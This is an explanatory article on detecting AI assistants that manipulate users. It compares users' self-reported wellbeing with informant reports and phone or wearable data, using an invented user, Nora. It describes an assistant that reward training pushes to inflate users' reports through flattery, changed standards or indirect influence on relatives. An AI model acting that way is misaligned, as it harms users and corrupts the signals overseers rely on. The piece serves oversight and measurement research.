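# Gaps between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing as a sign of manipulation by AI assistants

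## What a gap between self-reports and outside measures can show

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Psychologists and doctors mostly measure it by asking people questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" A company that runs an AI assistant can ask its users the same question and train the assistant to raise their answers. But the assistant can raise users' answers without improving their lives, so anyone checking on it needs a second source of evidence. If users' answers rise but their relatives and friends report no change and records of their behaviour show none, manipulation by the assistant is one possible explanation, but not the only one.

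Nora, an invented user, rates her satisfaction with her life at 6 out of 10 in March. She talks with an assistant most evenings, and in June she answers 8. Her sister, who sees her every week, rates Nora's life at 6 both times. The assistant may have flattered Nora into a higher number, or Nora may have stopped lying awake with dread for the first time in years and not mentioned it to her sister.

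Nora's own answer is a self-report. Her sister's is an informant report, which is an account of a person's wellbeing from someone who knows them. A behavioural marker is a record of something Nora does, such as how long she sleeps or how often she sees friends, that researchers take as a sign of how she is. Each of these sources of evidence about Nora's wellbeing is called a channel. The gap is the self-report minus an outside measure of the same person, with both on a common scale. Researchers usually use standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary between people. If life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, Nora's 2-point rise is one standard deviation, while her sister's answer hasn't changed.

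A thumbs-up for one of the assistant's replies rates the assistant, so it belongs to none of these channels. Nora could give one even on the worst day of her year. Most of the evidence about AI systems that learn to please people concerns ratings of this kind, so it applies to users' reports about their lives only by analogy.

### A model of the gap

Write W for Nora's wellbeing. Nobody observes W directly. It is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from what several imperfect measures share. Her self-report S and an outside measure O then look like this:

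S = λW + m + e

O = λW + u

Here λ is validity, how strongly a measure follows wellbeing. With every quantity in standard deviations and no inflation, λ is the correlation between the measure and W. The term m is inflation, a rise in the self-report that the assistant causes without a matching rise in wellbeing. The term e collects Nora's own error and bias, such as her mood on the day or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, and u does the same for her sister. Subtract the second line from the first:

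S − O = m + e − u

The method is useful because the gap does not depend on W. A real improvement raises both measures by the same amount, so an investigator can look for inflation without first determining how well Nora's life is going.

A rise in the gap is evidence that m has risen only if e and u have not changed and the two measures have the same, constant validity. If the self-report has a validity of 0.7 and the sister's report 0.5, the difference contains an extra term, (0.7 − 0.5)W, and a real improvement of one standard deviation raises the gap by 0.2 without any inflation.

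Inflation can also enter O, and it then cancels out of the gap along with W. Whether this happens depends partly on how the informant's question is worded. *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* separates what a caregiver thinks the patient would answer from what the caregiver independently thinks is the case. If Nora tells everyone that life is wonderful, a sister who has to predict Nora's answer will say 8, and the gap will vanish. A test for manipulation should therefore ask the sister for her own view.

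The first equation also shows why training on self-reports rewards inflation. If the reward is S and λ is, say, 0.6, then one unit of real improvement adds 0.6 to the reward and one unit of inflation adds 1. Training searches for whatever raises the reward, so it will favour whichever is easier to produce. Better sleep, closer friends or a tolerable job take months and depend mostly on things outside the chat, while a few well-placed remarks may be enough to change how someone answers a questionnaire. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss the general problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* as feedback tampering, in which a system influences the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user. The incentive depends on how much power the system has over people, and it grows when training optimises over long stretches of time, because the system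 can then influence people gradually. Training may not produce this behaviour despite the incentive, but experiments with simulated users have shown that it can.

### Response shift

The best-studied alternative explanation to manipulation is that a person has changed the standard by which they judge their life, so they score the same life differently. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager described this problem in 1976, in research on efforts to change organisations. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reprints their definitions. Alpha change is a change in what is being measured, on a scale that stays the same. In beta change, the person has also recalibrated the scale, so part of Nora's move from 6 to 8 comes from the recalibration. In gamma change, the person has redefined what is being measured, as when Nora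 judges her life by her friendships in March and by how calm she feels in June.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a separate line of work in education. In 1979 Howard and colleagues reported on a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, yet in interviews they said the workshop had helped them. It had changed their view of how dogmatic they were at the start. Anyone who compared only the two sets of scores would have concluded that the workshop did harm, so a response shift can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one.

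Sprangers and Schwartz later brought the idea into medicine and divided it into three types by cause. Recalibration is a change in how a person uses the rating scale. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Reprioritisation is a change in what matters most to a person, as when someone disabled in a car crash comes to value relationships more than physical ability. Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person takes a term to mean, as when someone who has been depressed starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

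Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an effect that occurs when change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the scores. Taken literally, that would cover every sort of inflation, but they narrow it by assuming that the cause is a change in what the self-evaluation means to the person. They distinguish it from response bias, such as giving the answer that seems to be wanted. An assistant could raise Nora's score either way. She might judge her life more gently than she did in March, or she might judge it as before but say 8 because she is fond of the assistant and wants it to do well. In the model, a shift that comes from elsewhere in her life belongs to e, and one that the assistant causes without a matching gain in wellbeing belongs to m.

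Howard's remedy was the then-test. After the second questionnaire, the researcher asks people to judge their earlier state again by the standards they hold now. If Nora looks back in June and gives March an 8, her whole rise was a change of standard, but if she gives it a 6, her standard has held. Rees, Clarke and colleagues (2005) used the method in *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, with 55 patients and 43 of their partners. On a scale of cancer-related distress, the patients' scores fell by 1.2 points over the first three months. But looking back, they rated their distress at diagnosis 1.0 point higher than they had at the time, so by a constant standard the fall was 2.2 points. The partners, rating their own distress, shifted by 1.4 points. If they had been informants about the patients, we would have had reason to worry about u as well as e,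 because people close to a patient go through the same months and their standards may change too.

The then-test depends on memory and on people's beliefs about how they must have changed. Rees and colleagues concede that patients may rate their past lower because they feel that treatment ought to have helped, or to please the doctor. Schmitt and colleagues found the opposite among 110 students rating a college course, who remembered the start of the course more favorably than they had rated it at the time. Students who had taken the first exam did not differ in this from those who hadn't. If an assistant had persuaded Nora that she had made progress, that belief would directly bias her then-test. She would look back, rate March a 4, and appear to have gained even more.

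### When a raised report is manipulation

Whether inflated self-reports count as manipulation depends on how they became inflated. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Here, an assistant manipulates a user's self-report when its training rewards higher reports, it raises the report by means the user does not know of or has not agreed to, and the user's wellbeing does not rise to match. The gap is evidence only about the third condition. An investigator has to check the training set-up for the first and the conversations for the second.

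This definition leaves out intent, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it in an AI system. Carroll and colleagues point out that a definition without intent also covers a system that does something covert and harmful once, by accident. This problem matters less for a test that averages over thousands of users, because isolated accidents usually have little effect on the average.

Whether a gap suggests manipulation depends a good deal on consent. Therapists, for example, often try to change their patients' standards, and patients come to them for that. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, reanalysed four trials to see how much of the reported benefit came from response shift, which includes such changes in standards. In the two insomnia trials, which they pooled, treated patients' scores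 for "difficulty staying asleep" fell further than the overall improvement in their insomnia could explain, probably because the therapy taught them that waking at the end of a sleep cycle is normal. The control group showed no significant shift of this kind. Allowing for the shift cut the estimated improvement from 1.92 standard deviations to 1.75, about 9 per cent. The correction was negligible for a therapy meant to strengthen cancer survivors' sense of meaning, and it slightly increased the estimated benefit of a depression treatment for people with diabetes.

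Those figures suggest that ordinary therapeutic shifts are too small to account for a large rise in scores. They are weaker evidence against inflated scores, because the method of Verdam and colleagues detects a shift when one answer changes differently from the others on the same questionnaire. An influence that raised every answer together would look like real improvement. Only a measure from outside the questionnaire could reveal it, and Verdam and colleagues propose comparing patients' reports with physical recordings of their sleep.

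Two assistants could each raise Nora's rating from 6 to 8 by changing her standard. One truthfully tells her that most people wake during the night, and she stops worrying about her own waking. The other tells her every week that hardly anyone over thirty has close friends, until she no longer lowers her rating for being lonely. With the first assistant, part of the rise is real because worrying less is itself a gain in wellbeing. She also knows what changed her mind and would probably agree to it again. The second assistant has talked her out of a complaint she could have acted on.

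*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, a paper on how patients value their own health, presents the argument that response shift should cause no concern because it reflects adaptation and coping. This is persuasive for an incurable illness but much weaker for loneliness, because people who lower their standards for companionship lose a reason to seek more of it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The first answer deserves more weight here, because a person who approves afterwards is judging by the standard they hold after the change.

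### Other reasons for a widening gap

Some real gains are invisible from outside. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested PEACH, a smartphone coach whose chatbot spoke with people twice a day for three months. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, a later paper on the same coaching, reports that the most popular goal among the 1,523 adults in the trial, chosen by 26.7 per cent, was to reduce negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious and low. Someone who reaches that goal may look much the same to a sister. In the model, the sister's report has lower validity for this kind of change than Nora's own, and the part of W it misses appears as a gap.

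Informants can also lose touch. If Nora used to spend evenings with her sister and now spends them with the assistant, her sister's answer in June will be based on an old impression and will miss any improvement or decline. An assistant can cause this without changing any of Nora's self-reports.

The gap can also change because of who answers. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, another analysis of data from the PEACH trial, reports that only 552 of the original 1,523 participants completed the questionnaire at the end. If contented users keep answering while unhappy ones stop, the average self-report rises though nobody's life has changed, and the gap widens if informants continue to answer for everyone. Switching informants, for instance from a partner to a parent, can also change the informant ratings without any change in the users' lives.

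Gaps do widen without manipulation. *Patient-proxy agreement on change in acute stroke patient-reported outcome measures* (Lapin, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) followed 41 stroke patients through about five weeks of rehabilitation, with a relative answering the same questions about each. On global mental health, where the population's standard deviation is 10 points, the patients' scores rose by 1.9 while the relatives' scores for them fell by 2.6, so the gap grew by nearly half a standard deviation. Lost contact is unlikely to be the reason, since 35 of the 41 relatives lived with the patient. Patients' and relatives' scores also diverged significantly on fatigue and satisfaction with social life, but not on physical function, pain or sleep. This pattern fits the idea that outsiders miss inner changes, but it fits equally well with a suggestion the paper cites, that observers give more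 weight to bad news than to good. The sample is small, and the relatives were told to answer as they thought the patient would. Even so, treating every widening gap as a sign of manipulation would have produced a false alarm here.

### Level, change and differences between groups

An investigator can look at the gap in three ways, which differ a good deal in what they can rule out. The level of the gap on a single day is the weakest evidence. Self-reports and informant reports of wellbeing typically correlate at only about 0.4, so if both scores are standardised, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.4)), or about 1.1. It is therefore not unusual for a user to score a full standard deviation above her sister's estimate. The level also doesn't show which of the two reports is wrong. *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* compared four raters of each patient,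 including the patient, and found that when one score was far out of line with the rest, it was most often the patient's. Six patients reported a high level of physical fitness while their relative, doctor and nurse all said that they could manage moderate activity at most.

The change in the gap over time is better evidence, because anything constant cancels. If Nora has always overrated her own wellbeing and her sister has always underrated it, both biases drop out of the difference between June and March, leaving Δm + Δe − Δu, where Δ stands for the change in each term. But the change is also noisier, because subtraction removes the lasting differences between people, on which much of the agreement between raters depends, and keeps the errors of both occasions. In the stroke study, agreement between patient and relative (on an index where 1 is perfect) ran from 0.42 to 0.84 at the second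 visit, but only from 0.06 to 0.53 for the change between visits. *Longitudinal proxy measurements in multiple sclerosis*, a two-year study of patients and the people close to them, found agreement on change of 0.30 for physical effects and 0.42 for psychological ones.

The strongest design assigns users at random to different groups and compares how far the average gap widens in each. If a random half of the stroke patients had received an assistant, the drift between patients and relatives would have appeared in both halves and cancelled out. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change anyway, so an investigator studying harm has to know how they would have changed without the system. A randomly assigned comparison group gives a practical estimate of that. Comparing Nora's group with people who have no assistant measures the effect of using one at all. If the comparison group instead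 uses the same assistant trained without wellbeing reports in its reward, the difference isolates the effect of that reward, which is closer to the question about manipulation.

Random assignment does not rule out explanations that involve the assistant's own effects. The gap could be wider in the assistant's group because users went through a response shift they welcomed or felt an inner relief that relatives missed, because the assistant took up evenings they would have spent with a sister, or because unhappy users quit one group more than the other. An investigator who finds a wider gap in that group knows that the assistant caused it, but still has to work out how. The comparison can show this across many users but not for Nora alone, because she cannot be in both groups, and it cannot settle whether her own 8 is real.

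## Families who rated one another's wellbeing

When Nora's rating rises to 8 and her sister's stays at 6, the weight each answer deserves depends on its validity, the λ in the equations above. Researchers can't find λ by checking answers against the truth, because wellbeing has no gold standard as height and school grades do (Lucas, 2018, *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*). People may misremember their feelings, struggle to turn them into a number, or not want to answer honestly. Researchers therefore ask several people about the same person and infer validity from how closely the answers agree.

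Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, recruited 335 students at the University of Toronto and both of their parents, a total of 1,005 people. The students had to be living with both biological parents, so that everyone in a family knew the others well. Each person answered questions about their own past six months and about the other two family members, so everyone had one self-report and two informant reports. Most families answered in separate rooms at the laboratory. A hundred families answered at home, with instructions not to discuss their answers until everyone had finished.

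The questions covered satisfaction with life as a whole, average satisfaction across six areas (such as work, health and friendships), how often the person had pleasant feelings, and how often they had unpleasant ones.

### Separating wellbeing from the rater

Researchers analyse such answers with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske described in 1959. It is a table of correlations between several things, each measured in several ways. Here the "traits" are the questionnaire's four topics and the "methods" are the raters.

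Suppose Nora and her sister each rate Nora's life satisfaction and how often she feels low. If people who rate their own life satisfaction highly also tend to get high ratings from their sisters, that is evidence that both ratings measure life satisfaction. But suppose Nora's two answers fit each other much better than either fits her sister's. Some of that fit must come from Nora as a rater, perhaps because she rates everything about herself favorably. A questionnaire that only Nora fills in cannot separate her wellbeing from this habit.

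Zou and colleagues found both patterns. Different raters' answers to the same questions always correlated at more than 0.25, and one rater's answers to different questions correlated more strongly than different raters' answers did. They put the second pattern down to a general tendency to rate a person favourably or unfavourably, and they built it into a statistical model. In simplified form, each rating x is

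x = aT + bB + error

where T is the thing rated, such as life satisfaction, and B is the bias of that particular rater. Every rater has one bias factor, which affects all the ratings they give. Behind life satisfaction and the other topics stands a single latent variable, wellbeing, which corresponds to W in the earlier equations. Fitting the model means finding the values of a, b and the other coefficients that best reproduce the correlations between all the ratings.

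The coefficient a, which links a person's own rating of life satisfaction to life satisfaction itself, was 0.60. Life satisfaction was almost the same thing as the wellbeing factor, with a coefficient of 0.96. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a validity of 0.58, and squaring that shows that about 33 per cent of the variance in people's answers reflects differences in wellbeing. For all four topics, 29 to 38 per cent of the variance in a single rater's answers was valid in the narrower sense of reflecting the topic itself.

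Only part of the other two thirds of the variance is random error. People answered the three statements about life satisfaction consistently, with a reliability of 0.83 to 0.89, so about half of the variance in their scores was shared across the statements but not with their relatives' ratings. Good moods on the day, flattering self-images and private knowledge could all produce this, as could an assistant that made users describe everything about their lives more warmly.

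Zou and colleagues found that self-ratings were as valid as ratings by one relative. They compared a model that let validity differ between kinds of rater with a simpler one that kept it the same. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against complexity and is better when lower. The simpler model scored 30,993 and the other 31,102. By the usual convention, a difference of more than 10 is very strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

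That result assumes that variance shared by raters is valid and variance unique to one rater is error. *Personality and Life-Satisfaction*, Schimmack's later analysis of several such datasets, makes this assumption explicit. If Nora has stopped lying awake with dread and told no one, her relief is part of her wellbeing, but the model would count it as error in her self-rating. The assumption therefore makes self-reports look less valid than they are when people know things about themselves that others can't see, and it makes everyone's ratings look too valid if all the raters make the same mistake.

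Zou and colleagues also told informants to answer from the other person's perspective, so a student rated the statement "In most ways my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal." The study therefore does not show whether a relative's own opinion of the person's wellbeing, which a test for manipulation needs, is equally valid.

### From validity to agreement

If Nora's answer and her sister's each have validity λ and their errors are unrelated, the two answers should correlate at λ × λ, because wellbeing is the only thing that connects them. A validity of 0.6 predicts a correlation of 0.36, so two people can each rate the same life moderately well and still disagree a good deal.

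The wider literature fits this fairly well. Schneider and Schimmack's 2009 meta-analysis, which Lucas cites, found an average correlation of 0.42 between self-reports and informant reports of wellbeing across 44 samples with 8,897 people. If both kinds of report are equally valid, each has a validity of about 0.65. Agreement was better for life satisfaction and happiness than for unpleasant feelings, as it was in the Toronto families.

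Agreement about loneliness is similar or higher, even though one might expect people to hide it. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work on agreement between people and their informants. For people with a partner, agreement was 0.37 with friends, 0.43 with parents and 0.66 with the partner. For people without a partner, it was 0.43 with friends and 0.56 with parents. Agreement depends on who the informant is, so a service that let users nominate anyone they liked would get informants of very uneven quality.

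Asking people for more detail about their days does not seem to bring their self-reports closer to informants' ratings. *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary questions about life as a whole with the day reconstruction method, in which people go through a recent day episode by episode and report how they felt. Informants' ratings matched answers to the ordinary questions as well as or better than they matched the day reconstructions.

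A single correlation between two raters cannot show whose ratings are more valid. A correlation of 0.36 between Nora's ratings and her sister's could arise if both had a validity of 0.6, or if Nora's had a validity of 0.9 and her sister's 0.4. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*, an essay on a standard wellbeing questionnaire, describes a real dispute of this kind. In 1976 Andrews and Withey estimated that 65 per cent of the variance in self-ratings was valid, but only 15 per cent of the variance in informant ratings, which fits the correlation of 0.32 between them. According to the essay, their model counted bias specific to self-ratings as validity.

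With three raters the problem becomes solvable. If Nora's mother and father also rate her, and all errors are independent, then

λ² for Nora = (Nora–mother correlation × Nora–father correlation) ÷ mother–father correlation

When all three correlations are 0.36, the formula correctly gives Nora's valid variance as 36 per cent. Suppose the parents have talked about her so often that they share some mistakes, and this raises the correlation between their ratings to 0.50. The formula now gives 26 per cent for Nora and 50 per cent for each parent, which makes the parents look like better judges of her wellbeing than she is, although nobody's real validity has changed.

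### Adding more informants

Nora can give only one self-report, but an investigator can ask several people about her. Averaging helps because wellbeing enters every answer in the same way while independent errors partly cancel. For k informants with equal validity λ, the valid share of the variance in their average is

kλ² ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between one informant and another. With independent errors r is simply λ². If λ is 0.6, valid variance rises from 36 per cent for one informant to 1.08 ÷ 1.72, or about 63 per cent, for three.

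Zou and colleagues did this calculation for scores that combined all four topics. The correlation with the wellbeing factor was 0.62 for a self-rating, 0.77 for an average of three informants and 0.81 for an average of all four raters. Valid variance rises from 38 per cent with the self-rating to 59 per cent with three informants, somewhat less than the 65 per cent that fully independent errors would have given. The 0.77 is a projection from the model, since each person in the study had only two other family members to act as informants.

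Part of the shortfall probably comes from errors that parents share. When rating a third family member, mothers and fathers agreed with each other more than either agreed with the student. Zou and colleagues reject the explanation that students were worse judges, because people's self-ratings agreed better with students' ratings of them than with parents' ratings.

An older study allows a rough estimate of this loss. *Subjective Well-Being* (Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz, 2009) reprints work with Illinois students in 1986, in which at least three relatives and three friends rated each student's happiness. Two relatives agreed with each other at 0.65 on average and two friends at 0.49, but a relative and a friend agreed at only 0.32. The table shows what the formula gives for informants with a validity of 0.6, first with independent errors and then with relatives who agree at 0.65.

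| Number of informants | Valid variance, independent errors | Valid variance, relatives agreeing at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 53% | 44% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |
| 10 | 85% | 53% |

The figure in the last column cannot exceed 0.36 ÷ 0.65, or 55 per cent, however many relatives an investigator asks. Two unconnected informants give almost as high a figure. The 55 per cent limit is close to a worst case, because it treats all the extra agreement within a family as error, and some of it may be real knowledge of what Nora is like at home. Still, a sister, a colleague and an old friend will usually tell an investigator more than a sister and two parents, and Zou and colleagues likewise recommend combining parents with friends.

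A better estimate of wellbeing is not necessarily a better test for inflated self-reports. Suppose an assistant inflates Nora's self-report by 2 points, and an investigator averages it with three informants' reports that have not changed. The average still rises by half a point, a quarter of the inflation. A company that trained its assistant on such an average would weaken the incentive to inflate self-reports but not remove it.

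To detect inflation, the investigator should average only the informants' ratings and subtract that average from the self-report. This keeps all of the inflation in the gap while reducing the informants' noise. If the self-report and every informant's rating have a validity of 0.6, the gap for one user has a standard deviation of 1.13 with one informant, 1.02 with three relatives of the kind in the table, and 0.92 with three independent informants. Adding informants cannot bring it below 0.80, because the error in Nora's own report remains.

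Some of that error is momentary. Lucas describes a survey that asked people the same life-satisfaction question twice within an hour, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. Asking Nora on several days would therefore reduce the noise and the false alarms it causes. It would not correct her lasting habits as a rater or inflation that persists from day to day.

### A rise shared by every user

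All the evidence so far consists of correlations, which show whether people who score high on one measure also score high on another, but give no information about averages. If an assistant raised every user's self-report by one standard deviation, the differences between users would stay the same, and the correlation with informants would remain 0.36. An investigator who repeated the Toronto analysis would again find that a third of the variance was valid, and might conclude that the self-reports were as trustworthy as before.

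If the size of the inflation varied between users with a standard deviation of 0.7, unrelated to their wellbeing, the correlation would fall from 0.36 to about 0.29. But an assistant that learned one effective habit and used it on everybody would produce fairly even inflation, the case where correlations are least useful.

The remedy is to model the averages too. Each measure gets an intercept τ, the expected score for someone whose wellbeing is at the reference point, so a self-report becomes S = τ + λW + e. If every user's self-report is inflated by the same amount, the self-report's τ rises by that amount. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for whether a questionnaire works the same way for different groups, occasions or raters. Metric invariance means that λ is the same, so a given difference in wellbeing produces the same difference in scores. Scalar invariance means that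 τ is the same as well, which is necessary for equal scores to indicate equal wellbeing.

Suppose that between March and June the average self-report in a group of users rises by 1.0 standard deviation and the average informant report by 0.2. If the informants' intercept has not changed and λ is 0.6 for both, average wellbeing has risen by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or a third of a standard deviation. That accounts for 0.2 of the rise in self-reports, and the remaining 0.8 is a change in the self-report intercept. Because this method compares raters, it can reveal the across-the-board rise that the method of Verdam and colleagues would miss.

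The calculation needs the assumption about informants because there are two observed changes and three unknown ones: in wellbeing, in the self-report's intercept and in the informants' intercept. Unless one of the unknown changes is fixed, the data would fit equally well if people had inflated their self-reports or if informants had begun to rate the same level of wellbeing lower.

Research on personality suggests that intercepts often differ between raters. *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* tested five broad traits and 30 narrower ones with data from 3,253 people. Thirty of the 35 scales passed metric invariance, which is enough to compare people's relative standing, but 28 failed scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages. If the same is true of wellbeing questionnaires, that is another reason to rely on the change in the gap rather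 than its level.

On average, people describe themselves about as favourably as others describe them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, found an average difference between self-reports and informant reports of only −0.038 standard deviations. The averages can still differ on particular topics. Mund and colleagues report from earlier studies that parents and friends, though not partners, tend to underestimate how lonely someone is.

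Agreement between the two reports can mislead an investigator. Suppose a lonely man rates his social life at 4, while his friends, who underestimate his loneliness, rate it at 6. If an assistant persuades him to rate it at 6, the reports match and the size of the gap falls from 2 to 0. Investigators need to keep the sign of the gap, measured as his rating minus his friends' rating. It rises from −2 to 0, the same 2-point increase as for someone who started level with their friends and ended 2 points above them.

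### Whether informants only repeat what they hear

Relatives who rate a person's wellbeing may know little about it beyond what that person has told them. In that case, their agreement with the self-report doesn't confirm it, and an assistant that changes what Nora says about her life also changes how her sister rates Nora's wellbeing.

If the objection were literally true, and relatives and friends had no source except the person's own account, their ratings would agree only through that account. The correlation between the two groups would then be the product of their correlations with it. In the data of Sandvik and colleagues, the students' own happiness score correlated at 0.48 with the relatives' average rating and at 0.50 with the friends' average, which gives a product of 0.24. One questionnaire answer is a noisy record of what a person says, so the product should be divided by the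 reliability of the students' score, 0.72. This raises the predicted correlation between relatives and friends to 0.33, but the observed correlation was 0.44.

This apparent evidence of independent knowledge weakens when the calculation uses a fuller account from the students. They had also written answers to 19 open questions about their lives, which the researchers scored for happiness. With those scores, the same calculation predicts 0.41, nearly all of the observed agreement. That could happen if relatives and friends had merely listened to the students, or if the students had written honestly about something the others could see for themselves, so these correlations cannot show whether the others had independent knowledge.

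Better replies come from personality research, where investigators have varied who knows whom. In *Agreement Among Judges of Personality*, Funder, Kolar and Blackman (1995) collected ratings of 184 people from themselves, their parents, college acquaintances, hometown acquaintances, and strangers. Acquaintances who had never met each other agreed as well as those who had, so informants do not need to talk to each other to agree. Each of them could still have heard the same story from the person they rated. Earlier work by Funder is relevant to that possibility, because strangers who had only watched people on video agreed with those people's self-ratings more than chance would explain. Close acquaintances agreed much more, perhaps because they had observed more or because they had been told more.

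The strongest reply comes from *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, which compared people's ratings of their own daily behaviour, and other people's ratings of it, with unobtrusive recordings of what they did over four days. Each kind of rating helped predict the recorded behaviour in ways the other did not. Informants could not have improved the prediction if they had only repeated what they had heard. The study concerned behaviour, though, and Nora's sister can observe how much Nora talks more easily than how content Nora is.

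*Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning* studied older adults in a 16-week exercise programme and suggests that informants' ratings may help predict later wellbeing. When informants rated a participant's life satisfaction higher at the start, the participant tended to report higher satisfaction at the end, in an analysis that also included the participant's own earlier answers. But informants and participants can disagree about the direction of change. In the same study, participants' ratings of their ability to handle money fell on average, while informants' ratings of it rose.

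So informants do more than repeat what they are told, but no one has measured how much repetition contributes to their ratings of wellbeing. The more it contributes, the less sensitive the gap is to inflated self-reports. If half of any inflation in what Nora says reaches her sister's rating, a 2-point inflation produces a gap of 1 point. A system might even come to exploit this by influencing informants through the user. Asking the sister what she has seen, such as whether Nora keeps appointments or laughs at dinner, should reduce the problem, though it makes the rating more like a behavioural marker.

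Informants could also be accurate because they know someone's personality, which would make them poor at noticing change. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* describes two studies that reached opposite conclusions about what self-reports and informant reports have in common. One found that it was satisfaction with important parts of life, while the other found that it was personality, such as being cheerful or prone to depression. A sister who knows that Nora is cheerful can make a good guess at her life satisfaction without knowing how her year has gone.

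Such a guess could be very good. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) combined self-reports and informant reports, mainly from 20,886 Estonian speakers, and corrected the correlations for imperfect agreement between raters. Predictions from personality then correlated with life satisfaction at about 0.80 to 0.90, while life satisfaction ratings made roughly ten years apart correlated at 0.70. Schimmack reanalysed these data along with others and got a lower figure, with personality explaining about half of the variance in life satisfaction. He also objects that the study measured general satisfaction with one item placed among the personality questions, which may have changed how people answered it.

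Even on Schimmack's figure, much of what informants get right about people's wellbeing could be lasting temperament. The Toronto families rated one another only once, so the ratings' validity of about 0.6 measures how well raters tell happier people from unhappier ones. It does not show that a mother would notice if her son's life improved between March and June.

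## Phones, wearables and chat logs as behavioural markers

Nora's sister could miss that Nora had a good or bad spring if she judges mostly by what she knows of Nora's temperament. A phone and a wristband can record every day how Nora sleeps, moves and spends her evenings, without relying on anyone's impression of her. Researchers call this passive sensing, because the person only has to carry the devices. *Passive sensing at scale to advance the understanding of mental health* presents the hopeful case, in which changes in sleep and activity would identify people just before they become unwell. Passive sensing is also attractive as a test for manipulation, because an assistant's flattery can't bias a step counter's readings.

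There is also a reason to expect behaviour to follow mood. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* describes the theory of behavioural activation, according to which people stay depressed partly because they stop doing rewarding things. Depressed people tend to move around less, exercise less and sleep badly, and phones can detect all of this. But most of the research is about depression, so it covers the low end of wellbeing better than the difference between a tolerable life and a good one.

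### Four years of students' phones

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, followed undergraduates at the University of Washington for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some of the 497 students took part in more than one year, giving 705 person-years of data. An app on each student's phone logged location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices (a rough sign of whether other people were around), and a Fitbit wristband recorded steps and sleep. Most weeks the students also answered a four-item questionnaire about anxiety and depression, and at the end of term they answered a longer one on depression. About 47 per cent of the weekly reports and 40 per cent of the end-of-term ones indicated at least mild symptoms.

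Of the single behavioural features, students' sleeping less over the past two weeks and unlocking their phones more often at night correlated most strongly with more symptoms in these reports. But Xu and colleagues say only that these correlations were "above 0.1" in size, and two quantities that correlate at 0.1 share 1 per cent of their variance.

Xu and colleagues then tested 18 algorithms that combine many features to predict whether a student would report at least mild symptoms. They tested them on a year left out of the training, across the start of the pandemic, and on students who came back in a later year, whereas most earlier studies had used a single population over a short period. They concluded that the algorithms "can barely generalize across datasets". The best one, their own, beat the baseline by 15.9 per cent on balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of students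 with symptoms that an algorithm flags and the share without symptoms that it clears, and guessing scores 50 per cent. Even if the gain means 15.9 percentage points above guessing, the algorithm gets about a third of cases wrong, and Xu and colleagues call it far from practical use.

The pandemic illustrates one reason for such failures. In the springs of 2020 and 2021, the students' daily step counts were down by nearly half, but the share of reports with at least mild symptoms varied by only about 3 percentage points between the years. Partly different students took part each year. Steps used as a stand-in for wellbeing would have shown a collapse that the students did not report. In the terms of the previous section, the marker's intercept had fallen. If a company had launched an assistant in March 2020, the gap between its users' self-reports and their step counts would have widened sharply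 regardless of what the assistant did.

A test for manipulation needs markers that track change within the same person, and evidence for such markers is limited. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a 2025 systematic review, looked for studies that tracked people with a depression diagnosis for at least 12 weeks. Of 12,997 articles, nine qualified, with samples ranging from 45 to 2,200 participants. Only one of the nine distinguished between states such as worsening, relapse and recovery.

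### Accurate records with low validity

Nora's wristband may count her steps almost perfectly and still give little information about her wellbeing. She walks more when her bus route closes and less when she starts working from home. In the equation O = λW + u, these causes are part of u. A better wristband would not remove them, because they aren't measurement errors. Averaging over more days wouldn't either, because the bus route stays closed.

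The correlation between a marker and a self-report is the product of their validities, as it is for two raters. If the questionnaire has a validity of 0.6, roughly that of the life-satisfaction ratings in the Toronto families, a marker that correlates with it at 0.1 has a validity of about 0.17. A real improvement of one standard deviation then raises the self-report by 0.6 and the marker by only 0.17. This widens the gap by 0.43, about twice as much as in the earlier example with Nora's sister, so with a marker this weak, an honest assistant that helped its users would look like a manipulative one.

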